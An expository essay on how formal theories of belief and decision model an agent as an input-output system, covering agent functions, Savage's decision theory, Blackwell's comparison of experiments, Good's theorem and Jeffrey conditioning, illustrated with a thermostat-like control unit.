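# Agents as Input-Output Systems: How Formal Models of Belief Represent the World and Its Boundary with the Agent

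## What does it mean to model an agent by its inputs and outputs?

Formal theories of rational belief and choice mostly model an agent as something that receives inputs from a world outside it, processes them, and sends outputs back. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person with eyes and hands fits this definition, as does a robot with cameras and motors or a program that reads keystrokes and writes files.

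The phrase "can view" matters because the agent picture is a tool for analysing systems, and whoever uses it decides what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the world. In the textbook's example, we could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when it receives "2 + 2 =", but this would not help us understand calculators.

The vocabulary of inputs and outputs comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying any object, animal or machine, through the relation of its output to its input, leaving aside its internal structure. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to extrapolate an aircraft's track over the time a shell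 needs to reach it. The essay defines input as "any event external to the object that modifies this object in any manner", which includes even a kick. In later models, an input is only one item from a list of possible signals, and this narrowing may not be harmless.

### Histories, policies and environments

Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and a sensor's reading of it is correct with probability 0.8. The agent is a control unit that receives the reading, stores an estimate of the room's state and works a heater switch. The environment is everything else, including the air, the heater and the sensor. The sensor is included because the environment contains whatever produces the agent's inputs. The agent's only input is the reading, "cold" or "warm", which is the percept. Its action is the setting of the switch.

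*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a thesis on agents that learn by trial and error in unknown environments, divides time into cycles. In cycle t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ. In the thesis, a percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward, but the room supplies only an observation. The history is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, which gains one action-percept pair in every cycle and keeps all the earlier ones.

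Two rules generate it. A policy, written π, assigns to every history a probability for each possible next action. An environment, written ν, assigns to every history, together with the latest action, a probability for each possible next percept. Since the two rules take turns, the probability of a whole history is the product of their contributions:

P(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = π(a₁) × ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × … × ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

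Suppose the room is cold and the heater is too slow to warm it within two cycles. The policy starts with the heater off, then switches it on after a "cold" reading and off after a "warm" one. The history off, "cold", on, "cold" has probability 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two histories with one wrong reading (off, "cold", on, "warm" and off, "warm", off, "cold") each have probability 0.16. The history with two wrong readings has probability 0.04, so the four probabilities sum to 1. Any other two-cycle history, such as one in which the heater stays off after a "cold" reading, has probability 0 because this policy never produces it.

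The environment still defines what happens in the missing case. With the heater off, the second reading would again be "cold" with probability 0.8. For this reason *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general learning agents, calls the vertical bar in such formulas an abuse of notation. The environment takes actions as inputs and does not assign them probabilities, so no joint distribution over actions and percepts exists until someone supplies a policy. Under this policy, two environments that differ only in what would happen if the heater stayed off after "cold" produce the same distribution over histories, so no amount of data from the running system could tell them apart.

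Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. They separate the environment channel (how percepts depend on actions), the agent channel (how actions depend on percepts), and the joint process that results when the two run together. They ask how many states the smallest adequate predictive model of each needs. In their example, a hidden state has two possible values. At each step the agent either resets it by a fair coin flip or holds it unchanged, then receives a noisy reading of it. A model of the environment alone must cover arbitrarily long runs of holding. These runs generate infinitely many different probabilities for the hidden state, so the model needs infinitely many states. If the agent never holds more than twice before resetting, a model of the joint process needs only finitely many.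 A compact model fitted to the joint record of an agent and its world may therefore poorly predict how that world would respond to a different agent.

Little in the formalism marks one side as the agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape, and each has a work tape that the other cannot read. Hutter remarks on the symmetry, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) states exactly that if the set of actions is swapped with the set of observations, every agent becomes an environment and every environment an agent. Hutter breaks the symmetry by adding a reward for one machine to maximise. A theory of belief breaks it by attributing beliefs to only one side, but the exchange of signals does not require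 that side to be the control unit rather than the room.

### The agent function and the agent program

A policy completely describes an agent's behaviour, and for some purposes an agent is nothing more than its policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the view that there is no real distinction between the two. But a policy doesn't specify what happens inside the agent, and Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use separate names for an agent's behaviour and its internal workings.

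The agent function is the map from percept sequences to actions, an abstract mathematical object. The agent program is what computes it. A program runs on an architecture, which at each time step takes the program, its current internal state and the current percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. The program implements the function if, for every possible percept sequence, running it yields the actions that the function assigns. (Russell and Subramanian's map takes percepts alone, where Leike's takes the whole history. For a deterministic policy this makes no difference, since one can work out the agent's earlier actions from the percepts, as Hutter points out.)

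The agent function takes the whole percept sequence as input, but the program receives only the current percept, so it must keep anything it needs from the past in its internal state. In principle, it could store every percept and look up the whole sequence in a table of actions. *Intelligent Agents* describes such a table-driven agent to show that the approach is hopeless for all but the smallest problems. Even the control unit, with one reading a minute for an hour, would need an entry for every sequence of up to sixty readings, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ entries. A program that stores and updates a single number can often produce the same actions.

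Unlike functions, programs also take time to run. Russell and Subramanian consider the function that would score best in tournament chess against grandmasters, and claim that no program on an ordinary personal computer implements it. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but it would run out of time first. So a function can be computable but infeasible on a given machine, and no program may be able to meet a standard of rationality that applies to functions.

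An agent's beliefs link its percepts to its actions. The control unit receives a reading, revises its stored estimate, and sets the switch according to that estimate. An outside observer sees a single map from readings to switch settings, but the unit computes it in two steps. Theories of rational belief are about the first step, revising the estimate.

### Credence, prior and Bayes' rule

Most of those theories represent the stored estimate as a credence: a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The credences that an agent holds before the inputs in question arrive are its prior. Bayes' rule gives the credences it should hold afterwards. For the hypothesis that the room is cold and the percept "cold", the rule is:

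P(cold | "cold") = P("cold" | cold) × P(cold) / P("cold")

The denominator is the total probability of the reading across both states of the room. Suppose the control unit starts with a prior of 0.5 for cold and 0.5 for warm, and the sensor gives "cold" with probability 0.8 if the room is cold and 0.2 if it is warm. The total probability of a "cold" reading is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the new credence that the room is cold, the posterior, is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

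The posterior equals the sensor's reliability only because the prior is even. If the prior for cold were only 0.1, as it might be in midsummer, the same reading from the same sensor would give a posterior of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, and the agent should still think the room is probably warm.

The 0.8 and the 0.5 are different kinds of probability. The 0.8 describes how a piece of equipment behaves, while the 0.5 describes the agent's uncertainty about which of two possibilities is already true of the room. Hutter allows a probability distribution over environments to represent either kind. The environment may itself be random, or it may be definite while the agent has only partial information about which environment it is in. The two can also be combined, as they are in the room example.

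An observer cannot always tell from an agent's behaviour whether its program uses probabilities. Suppose that the room's state does not change, and that the control unit turns the heater on whenever its credence in cold is above 0.5. A second unit keeps a tally instead of calculating probabilities. It adds one for each "cold" reading, subtracts one for each "warm" reading, and heats when the tally is above zero. If the prior is even and the sensor is equally reliable in both states, the credence exceeds 0.5 exactly when "cold" readings outnumber "warm" ones. The two programs therefore implement the same agent function, and no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish them. A defender of credences can answer that the tally is a credence in other units, since a tally of n corresponds to odds of 4ⁿ to 1 in favour of cold. That seems right, but it is a claim about how to interpret the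 program, and the agent function does not determine whether it is true.

### Four assumptions

The picture takes four things for granted:

1. The channels are fixed. The possible percepts and the possible actions stay the same throughout.
2. All influence between agent and environment passes through those channels.
3. The world never alters the agent's computation. It can supply percepts, but the rule that processes them stays as it was.
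4. The agent need not appear in its own hypotheses. It can describe every way the world might be without describing itself.

Leike calls this kind of arrangement the dualistic model and considers it accurate for an algorithm that plays chess, Go or a video game. He adds that the model is often false, because real agents are part of their environment and are computed by it. He still uses it because he considers decision theory without it underdeveloped so far.

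Ordinary events can break a model whose inputs are percepts. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work, gives two examples. A psychedelic mushroom changes how a person thinks as well as what the person sees. An anvil that an agent drops on its own head ends the sequence of percepts instead of adding a percept of an anvil. Both would count as inputs under the 1943 definition, since both are external events that modify the object, but the percept model cannot represent either. The underlying reason, according to the related entry *Cartesian agent*, is that the atoms inside a human being are of the same kind as those outside.

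*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents such as AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, as "dualistic" and finds the same assumptions throughout the leading theories of rational agency. According to the paper, these theories also require the agent to be larger than its environment. The paper argues that embedded agents, which are parts of the world they reason about, do not even have well-defined input and output channels, because a large enough environment might contain other copies of the agent, and it would then be unclear which copy's inputs and outputs were meant.

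The control unit can have most of these problems even without any copies. Its circuits give off heat, which warms the room a little even though none of its actions caused the warming. If the room becomes hot enough to corrupt the memory that holds the estimate, the credence changes without a percept to justify the change. And if the circuits are close enough to the sensor to affect its readings, the hypotheses "the room is cold" and "the room is warm" are no longer enough to predict the next percept. The hypotheses would also have to describe the control unit and how much computation it is doing.

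## How does decision theory represent the world that sends the inputs?

The control unit revises its estimate of the room so that it can choose how to set a switch. Decision theory starts from that choice and examines what an agent has to assume about the world to choose well. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) set out the framework that most later work adopts or amends.

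In Savage's framework, the world is whatever the person is concerned about, and a state is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. For example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is the act that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage includes the answer in the description of each state, which makes four states instead of two. He thinks this can always be done, so that uncertainty about what an act would lead to becomes uncertainty about the state.

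In the room, the states are cold and warm, and the acts are heater on and heater off. The correct setting (on if cold, off if warm) has a payoff of 10, and the wrong one has a payoff of 0. We assume the heater is too slow to change the room's state before the payoff arrives. With a prior of 0.5 for each state, both acts have an expected payoff of 5.

Savage derives numbers such as the 0.5 from an agent's preferences among acts instead of assuming them. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, describe a representation theorem as the goal of this enterprise. The theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain postulates rank acts by expected utility, for some probability over the states and some utility over the consequences. The probability is the agent's credence, and it applies to states, never to acts.

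This separation of acts from states divides the agent from the world. The agent has credences about states and chooses among acts, and the description of a state cannot include the choice. If "cold, with the heater off" were a state, the act of turning the heater on would have to assign a consequence to a situation in which the heater stays off. Savage's list of things a person might be uncertain about ends with the entire past, present and future history of the universe. He objects to using that history as the world mainly because it is vague, but it would also include everything the person will do, so the true state would settle the act before the person chose it.

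### Signals and the value of a reading

Savage defines an observation as a function that gives each state an observed value. When there are finitely many values, the function partitions the states into cells, one for each value, and the agent learns which cell contains the true state. A perfect thermometer would put cold and warm states in separate cells, while a broken one that always read "warm" would put them in the same cell.

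The room's sensor does neither, because a cold room sometimes produces "cold" and sometimes "warm", and a function cannot give one state two values. The solution is the one that Savage used for the omelet. We add the question of whether the sensor is right to the description of the world:

| State | Credence | Reading | Payoff, heater on | Payoff, heater off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, sensor right | 0.4 | "cold" | 10 | 0 |
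| Cold, sensor wrong | 0.1 | "warm" | 10 | 0 |
| Warm, sensor right | 0.4 | "warm" | 0 | 10 |
| Warm, sensor wrong | 0.1 | "cold" | 0 | 10 |

The reading "cold" picks out the cell that contains the top and bottom rows. Within that cell the credence in cold is 0.8, as before.

An agent that will receive a reading can choose a plan that assigns an act to each possible reading. Savage calls such plans derived acts and treats the choice of one as a single decision, made before the reading arrives. A derived act is a policy for a history one percept long. The control unit has four derived acts. Always heating and never heating are worth 5 each, following the reading is worth 8, and doing the opposite is worth 2. The sensor raises the value of the decision from 5 to 8, so the unit should be willing to give up as much as 3 for it.

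Savage's example is a shopper who can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality. Without further information, the best choice is one pound, worth 1 unit of utility. The shopper may also taste a few grapes or ask another customer about them. If the taste or the answer can turn out in five ways, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans for how much to buy after each result, and the best plan is worth about 1.26. Seeing the quality directly would raise the value to 2.

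### When is one sensor better than another?

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) defines an experiment as a list of probability distributions over outcomes, one for each state. The distributions describe the noise, so the states leave it out. The room's sensor is a table of likelihoods with two rows, 0.8 and 0.2 for cold, and 0.2 and 0.8 for warm. This table is the sensor model, and it contains no prior.

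Suppose a faulty cable now flips the reading 10 per cent of the time. The reading that reaches the unit is correct if the sensor is right and the cable doesn't flip it, or if the sensor is wrong and the cable does. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and following it is worth 7.4.

The faulty cable lowers the value from 8 to 7.4 in this example, and no choice of payoffs or prior would make it more valuable than the good cable. A unit with a good cable could roll a ten-sided die and flip the reading whenever the die showed a 1. It would then have exactly the information that the faulty cable delivers, and could copy any plan that used it.

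Blackwell calls one experiment more informative than another if, for every set of available actions, it can attain any combination of expected losses, state by state, that the other can. He proved that an experiment is more informative in this sense than any experiment an agent could simulate from its outcomes. He proved the converse, that a more informative experiment can always be used to simulate a less informative one, only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with showing that the two comparisons agree for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction. In Kosenko's (2021) modern statement, every expected-utility maximiser prefers experiment A to experiment B exactly when some "garbling" matrix turns A's table into B's. The faulty cable corresponds to such a matrix, with 0.9 on the diagonal and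 0.1 off it.

Many pairs of sensors have no such relation. A frost detector, for example, might never read "cold" in a warm room but miss half of the cold rooms. With the payoffs above, following it is worth 7.5, which is less than the ordinary sensor's 8. The ranking reverses if heating a cold room earns 10, heating a warm room loses 90 and leaving the heater off earns nothing. After "cold" from the ordinary sensor, heating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so the unit should never heat and the sensor is worthless. The frost detector reads "cold" a quarter of the time and is always right when it does, so it is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Since each sensor is worth more in one of the two problems, neither is a garbling of the other, and which one carries more information depends on the decision it is used for.

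### Can free information do harm?

Any sensor is at least as informative as no sensor, because an agent can ignore the reading. This is the idea behind a theorem usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. According to the theorem, deciding after a free observation never has lower expected utility than deciding without it.

The proof takes one step. Write P(e) for the probability of a reading e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of an act a given that reading. The expected utility of an act chosen without a reading is the average of EU(a | e) over the possible readings. An agent that waits can choose a different act for each reading, and the average of the best values cannot be lower than the best of the averages:

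Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e)

In the room example, the left side is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. The right side is 5, because each act averages 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The two sides are equal when no reading would change the choice. In the midsummer case, with a prior of 0.1 for cold, leaving the heater off is worth 9. The room is probably warm even after a "cold" reading, so the heater stays off and the sensor adds no value.

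Others saw this before Good. Savage had called it almost obvious, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents that learn from uncertain evidence by Jeffrey's rule.

Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the claim is false without its assumptions. The agent must expect to update by Bayes' rule and then to maximise expected utility. A unit that expected to treat "cold" readings as evidence of warmth would expect to earn 2, and should refuse to look. The same acts must also remain available after the agent gets the information. Finally, getting the information must not itself reduce utility, and Savage saw that it can be hard to say when this holds.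 He considers a sick person who would rather not know whether the illness is fatal, because knowing would ruin the time left. Rather than call this refusal irrational, Savage suggests that the information itself does psychological harm, though he admits that this reading may look forced.

Finally, observing may change the payoffs of the acts only through what the agent learns. If taking a reading makes the unit's circuits heat the room, the unit is comparing acts in a heated room with acts in an unheated one, and the inequality no longer applies. Good's theorem therefore depends on the dualistic assumption that a percept informs the agent but otherwise changes neither the agent nor the world.

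### Can an agent have credences about its own acts?

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does not use Savage's division. Hájek explains in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that Jeffrey weights the utility of an act in each state by P(state | act), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. This is usually defined as P(state and act) divided by P(act). "The heater is on" is therefore a proposition with a probability, like "the room is cold", and the agent has one joint distribution over both. In terms of policies and environments, such an agent predicts its own policy probabilistically.

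This can change the values of the acts. Suppose the unit has usually set the heater correctly, so it has credence 0.8 that the room is cold given that it sets the heater to on, and 0.8 that the room is warm given that it sets the heater to off. Before any reading arrives, Jeffrey's formula values both acts at 8 and Savage's values them at 5, because Jeffrey's treats the act as evidence about the room. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that a unit that knows it has no reading should not expect its old success to continue. This seems right, but the defender has to correct the unit's beliefs about its own behaviour, and Savage's agent doesn't need such beliefs.

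The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory should exclude such beliefs. In the passages that Hájek quotes, Spohn points out that a person chooses the act he likes most, however probable it is. His choices therefore can't reveal probabilities for his acts, and a model of choice has no use for them. Bets don't reveal them either, because his willingness to bet on his own act depends on what he would gain, not on the odds.

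Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, develops the point about bets. Suppose that the unit has read "cold", so that turning the heater on is worth 8 and leaving it off is worth 2. Someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if it turns the heater on. At any price below 1, the unit does best by buying the bet and turning the heater on. Its fair price is therefore 1, and if credences are fair betting rates, it must be certain that it will turn the heater on. For Levi, leaving it off is then no longer a serious possibility, so the only options left are those that the theory of rational choice would recommend, and the theory has nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi denies that a deliberating agent should have credences about its options that serve as betting rates. He calls any other credences about them useless for deliberation, but does not call them incoherent.

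In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz discusses a weak and a strong version of the claim. The weak version rules out only credences of 0 and 1 in one's options, while the strong version rules out any credence in them. According to Levi, Rabinowicz objects that an agent may doubt whether it would perform the act after taking the bet. Levi replies that an act is not an option in his sense unless the agent is sure it can carry it out.

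Hájek rejects the inference from betting rates to credences. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for falling asleep would keep him awake. When a bet interferes with the event it is about, its price doesn't measure the credence the person had before the bet. He also denies that a deliberating agent must be certain of choosing rationally, or must already know which options are rational, since the purpose of deliberating is to find out. Following James Joyce, he holds that people have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, because that evidence includes their own volition.

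The objection of his that most threatens a clean boundary is that a ban on credences about the agent's own acts also rules out some credences about the world. Suppose he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq for his holiday. Then a credence that she will be worried fixes a credence that he will go, so he can't have the first without the second. Spohn and Levi can accept this, because to choose a holiday he needs to know only how worried she would be under each option. But then the agent, while it deliberates, can have only conditional credences about some facts about the world, including everything it believes its own choice will settle.

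Much of the disagreement is about what credences are for. Spohn is right that credences about acts play no role in Savage's theory, and Hájek grants this. But Hájek replies that they do play a role in Jeffrey's theory and in Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, where an agent starts with credences in its options and repeatedly raises its credence in the options that look better than its current mixture. He adds that credences mainly serve to record uncertainty, and that a person who has not yet decided what to do is uncertain. The arguments from betting show that choices cannot reveal credences about acts, but they do not show that a deliberating agent has none.

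### Small worlds

Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, but nobody could write down such a state for a real decision. In practice, people use what he calls a small world, which ignores some of the distinctions in a larger one. If the world is one brown egg in a box of twelve, "the brown egg is rotten" describes it completely. If the world is the whole box, the same sentence covers 2¹¹ states, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten.

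Two small worlds can be equivalent for one decision but not for the next. The table above has one state in which the sensor is right and one in which it is wrong, but it does not cover later readings. Suppose that the room stays as it is and the unit receives ten "cold" readings in a row. If the sensor errs independently each time, the odds in favour of cold are now 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. But suppose instead that the uncertainty is about the wiring, so that the sensor is either always right (with credence 0.8) or always wrong. Then the ten readings were bound to agree, and the odds are still 4 to 1. For a single reading, both descriptions give a credence of 0.8 and a payoff of 8. The likelihood table cannot distinguish them, because it gives only the probability of a single reading, averaged over any uncertainty about the wiring.

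Savage found a less obvious problem with consequences. In a small world, "owning a convertible" is a definite outcome, but its value depends on whether the buyer gets a long holiday in a warm place. A consequence in the small world is therefore an uncertain act in the larger one. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his postulates, and so yield a well-defined probability, but that this probability can differ from the larger world's.

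His example uses a continuous set of states, but the same calculation works with the room's two states, cold and warm. Suppose the larger world gives each a probability of 0.5, and the correct heater setting is worth 15 in a cold room, where pipes might freeze, and 5 in a warm one. A modeller who leaves out the pipes treats "correct setting" as one consequence with one value. The unit's preferences favour a correct setting in the cold over one in the warm by 0.5 × 15 to 0.5 × 5, or three to one. The modeller can explain this only by giving the unit a credence of 0.75 in cold. The utilities carry over to the coarser model, as Savage showed they always do in such cases, but the modeller has mistaken the extra value of a correct setting in a cold room for a stronger belief that the room is cold.

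The two probabilities agree if the difference in value between consequences doesn't depend on the small-world state. Savage thought this held for a lottery, since the number on the winning ticket normally doesn't affect how much one would enjoy the prize. He found no practical way to test for it in general, because checking it means taking the larger world seriously. He called this "ground for caution", though he thought the danger remote.

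Binmore (2017) goes further in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, quoting Savage as saying that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. In Savage's own book, "utterly ridiculous" describes a slightly different idea, that of choosing one plan for the whole of one's life in every detail, which he says is far beyond human ability. He saw no harm in principle in using the larger of two worlds. But he could not give general rules for choosing a small one, and left the choice to judgement and experience. Someone has therefore already decided which differences in the world an input could reveal before the agent in his theory receives any input.

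## What is an input to belief: a proposition, an experience or a signal?

In Savage's framework, a reading picks out a cell of states, and the agent becomes certain that the true state lies in that cell. Bayesian epistemologists, who study rational credence, call the corresponding rule conditionalization. If an agent with prior P learns a proposition E, its new credence Q in any hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H given E:

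Q(H) = P(H | E)

The input to conditionalization is a proposition, E. The rule therefore applies only after something has turned an experience, such as a glimpse or a sound, into a proposition. It does not specify which proposition that should be.

In *Probability*, a chapter of an online textbook, Richard Jeffrey shows how conditionalizing on a proposition can give the wrong credence. He proves that conditionalization is equivalent to two conditions together. Certainty requires the agent's new credence in E to be 1, and rigidity requires her credences conditional on E to stay the same. Suppose someone draws a jelly bean from a bag, knowing that half of the green beans are lime and half are mint. She sees that the bean is green, so the certainty condition holds for "green". But she also sees the shade, and she knows that among beans of that shade mint is twice as common as lime. Her credence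 in mint should now be 2/3, so rigidity fails, and conditionalizing on "green" would wrongly leave it at 1/2.

If she had received a telegram with the single word "green", and the sender's choice of word had revealed nothing else, 1/2 would have been correct. The two experiences make her certain of the same proposition about colour, but seeing the bean gives her more information. She should therefore conditionalize on everything she learned, which is hard if she has no words, and perhaps no concept, for the exact shade.

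### Observation reports

Long before Jeffrey wrote, philosophers disagreed about what experience provides. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. He called the certain part the given, meaning how things appear at the moment. Someone who seems to see a round red patch can be certain of that appearance, even though it is only probable that there is an apple on the table.

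In the 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, debated protocol sentences, the reports that were supposed to connect scientific theories to observation. Otto Neurath wanted these sentences to record that a named person perceived something at a certain time and place. He held that scientists could reject such a record, like any other sentence, if it conflicted with others they accepted. Moritz Schlick objected that this left no way to prefer science to a consistent fairy tale. He looked for certainty instead in momentary affirmations such as "here now blue", which he thought were certain only while a person was making them. Because he thought they lost this certainty once written down, they are a poor starting point for a theory of how beliefs develop over time.

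W. V. Quine started from the stimulation of a person's sensory receptors rather than from sentences about appearances or the objects that cause them. This choice avoids the question of which reports are certain, but a pattern of nerve firings is not true or false, so an agent can conditionalize only on a proposition that describes the pattern. The agent would need credences about such propositions, and hardly anyone has beliefs about the state of their own retina.

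### The cloth by candlelight

Jeffrey's alternative was to drop the requirement of certainty. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he writes that if Bayesians must update by conditionalizing, then he is no Bayesian. The example that made his view famous comes from his book *The Logic of Decision*, in the chapter on what he calls probability kinematics. An agent looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green, but in this light it might be blue or, much less probably, violet. The agent also has credences about whether the cloth will sell tomorrow, which depend on its colour:

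| Colour | Credence before | Credence after | Credence in a sale, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

No proposition about the colour has become certain, so there is nothing in the table to conditionalize on. But the glance has told the agent nothing about how colour affects sales. If rigidity holds for each colour, the agent can keep the last column and recalculate its credence in a sale as a weighted average. For any hypothesis H and any list of alternatives E₁, E₂, …, exactly one of which is true, Jeffrey's rule is:

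Q(H) = P(H | E₁) × Q(E₁) + P(H | E₂) × Q(E₂) + …

Before the glance, the credence in a sale is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.56. Afterwards, it is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.42. The credence falls because violet cloth is the most likely to sell, and the glance makes violet less likely. If one alternative becomes certain, the other terms become zero and the rule reduces to conditionalization.

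The rule suits experts who can judge better than they can explain. Another of Jeffrey's examples, in *Probability*, is a histopathologist who examines a slice of tumour under a microscope. She ends up with credences of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in three diagnoses, which have five-year survival probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Her credence that the patient will survive five years should then be about 0.68. She does not have to describe what she saw on the slide or be certain of anything about it.

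### Where do the new credences come from?

Jeffrey's rule takes the agent from new credences about colour to a new credence about sales, but it does not cover the step from the glance to the new credences about colour. In *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, Schwarz denies that it is a rule about changing beliefs at all. The formula follows from the ordinary laws of probability, given rigidity. He imagines someone who looks at tea leaves and comes to believe that the stock market will collapse. This belief is irrational unless the person already had some reason to trust tea leaves. Yet Jeffrey's rule permits it, because the person can take a high credence in a collapse as the input and adjust their other credences correctly.

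The credences an agent should adopt after an experience depend partly on what the agent believed before, so attaching a fixed set of new credences to each kind of experience would not fill the gap. After the same glance, a shopkeeper who had ordered mostly violet cloth should be less confident than Jeffrey's agent that the cloth is green. Jeffrey's figures of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 combine what the glance contributed with the agent's prior, and his rule does not separate the two.

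In 1978, Hartry Field proposed a way to separate them. For a proposition E and its negation, he represented an experience by a single number α, which is positive if the experience favours E, negative if it favours the negation, and zero if it favours neither:

Q(E) = exp(α) × P(E) / (exp(α) × P(E) + exp(−α) × P(not-E))

Here exp(α) is 2.718… raised to the power α. The experience determines α, and the update multiplies the prior odds on E by exp(2α), whatever those odds were.

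Daniel Garber replied in 1980 that this gives the wrong result when someone looks twice. Suppose that a glance at the cloth has an α of 0.5 in favour of green, so it multiplies the odds of green by about 2.72. With a prior of 0.30, the first glance raises the credence in green to 0.54. If the agent looks away and back, and the cloth looks exactly the same, a second glance raises the credence to 0.76 and a third to 0.90. By the tenth it is above 0.999. But the agent has learned almost nothing since the first glance, because the candle is as dim as before and whatever made the cloth look green the first time was bound to do so again.

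A defender of Field could set α to zero for the second glance. But if two identical experiences can have different values of α, then α depends on what the agent has already seen as well as on the experience.

The control unit had a similar problem when its doubt was about the wiring, and ten "cold" readings gave it no more evidence than one. Conditionalization handles that case without a special rule. After the first "cold", the unit is certain that the next reading will also be "cold", so the second reading changes nothing. This works because the unit already had a credence in the proposition that the second reading is "cold". In Field's model the agent has no such proposition about its experience, so it cannot represent that it expected to see the same thing again.

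Schwarz uses repeated glances to argue that no rule of Jeffrey's kind can solve the input problem. A full solution would be a function from the agent's current credences and present experience to its new credences. Suppose that one glance at a cloth has raised the credence that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4. A second glance should leave the credence at about 0.4. But if another agent has a credence of 0.4 without having seen the cloth, the same glance should raise it. To give both results, the function would need some other difference between the two agents' credences, such as a memory of the first glance. Memory helps only if the agent can identify the earlier experience precisely enough, and on Jeffrey's view agents have no propositions that do so. Schwarz does not claim that this argument is conclusive, but it explains why adding a better formula to Jeffrey's rule has been so difficult.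 The formula would need information about the agent's own experience, which Jeffrey wanted to leave out.

### Bayes factors and virtual evidence

Field's multiplier is a type of Bayes factor. The Bayes factor of green against blue is the new odds of green to blue divided by the old odds. In the cloth example, the odds start at 0.30 to 0.30 and end at 0.70 to 0.25, so the factor is 2.8.

In some cases, the order of experiences affects the final credence if the inputs are new credences but not if they are Bayes factors. Suppose that a person starts with a credence of 0.5 that the room is cold, moves to 0.8 after touching the radiator, and then moves to 0.6 after noticing that an open window frame feels mild. If the inputs are the credences 0.8 and 0.6, reversing them leaves the person at 0.8 instead of 0.6, because under Jeffrey's rule the latest input replaces the earlier one. If the inputs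 are the Bayes factors 4 and 0.375, multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 1 by both factors gives odds of 1.5 to 1, a credence of 0.6, in either order.

Carl Wagner proved a general result of this kind in 2002. When an agent updates by Jeffrey's rule on two different sets of alternatives, then under weak conditions the order makes no difference exactly when each experience has the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second. Jonathan Weisberg used the theorem in 2009 to construct a dilemma. The order of two experiences often should not matter, but if it does not, the theorem implies fixed multipliers like Field's, which Garber had shown to be unacceptable. Schwarz finds two gaps in this argument. The first is that Wagner's conditions do not hold for Garber's glances, because they bear on the same alternatives both times. The second is that Weisberg assumes an experience always bears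 on the same alternatives, whatever the agent already believes. But a look at the cloth is evidence about its colour for someone who knows the lighting, and about the lighting for someone who knows the colour.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl reached a rule based on ratios by another route. His method of virtual evidence (1988) adds a variable to the agent's model to stand for whatever the agent experienced. The agent only has to specify how probable the experience would be under each alternative, relative to the others, without describing the experience itself. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, say the method differs from Jeffrey's in direction. Jeffrey's input is a distribution over colours given the experience, while Pearl's is the likelihood of the experience given each colour.

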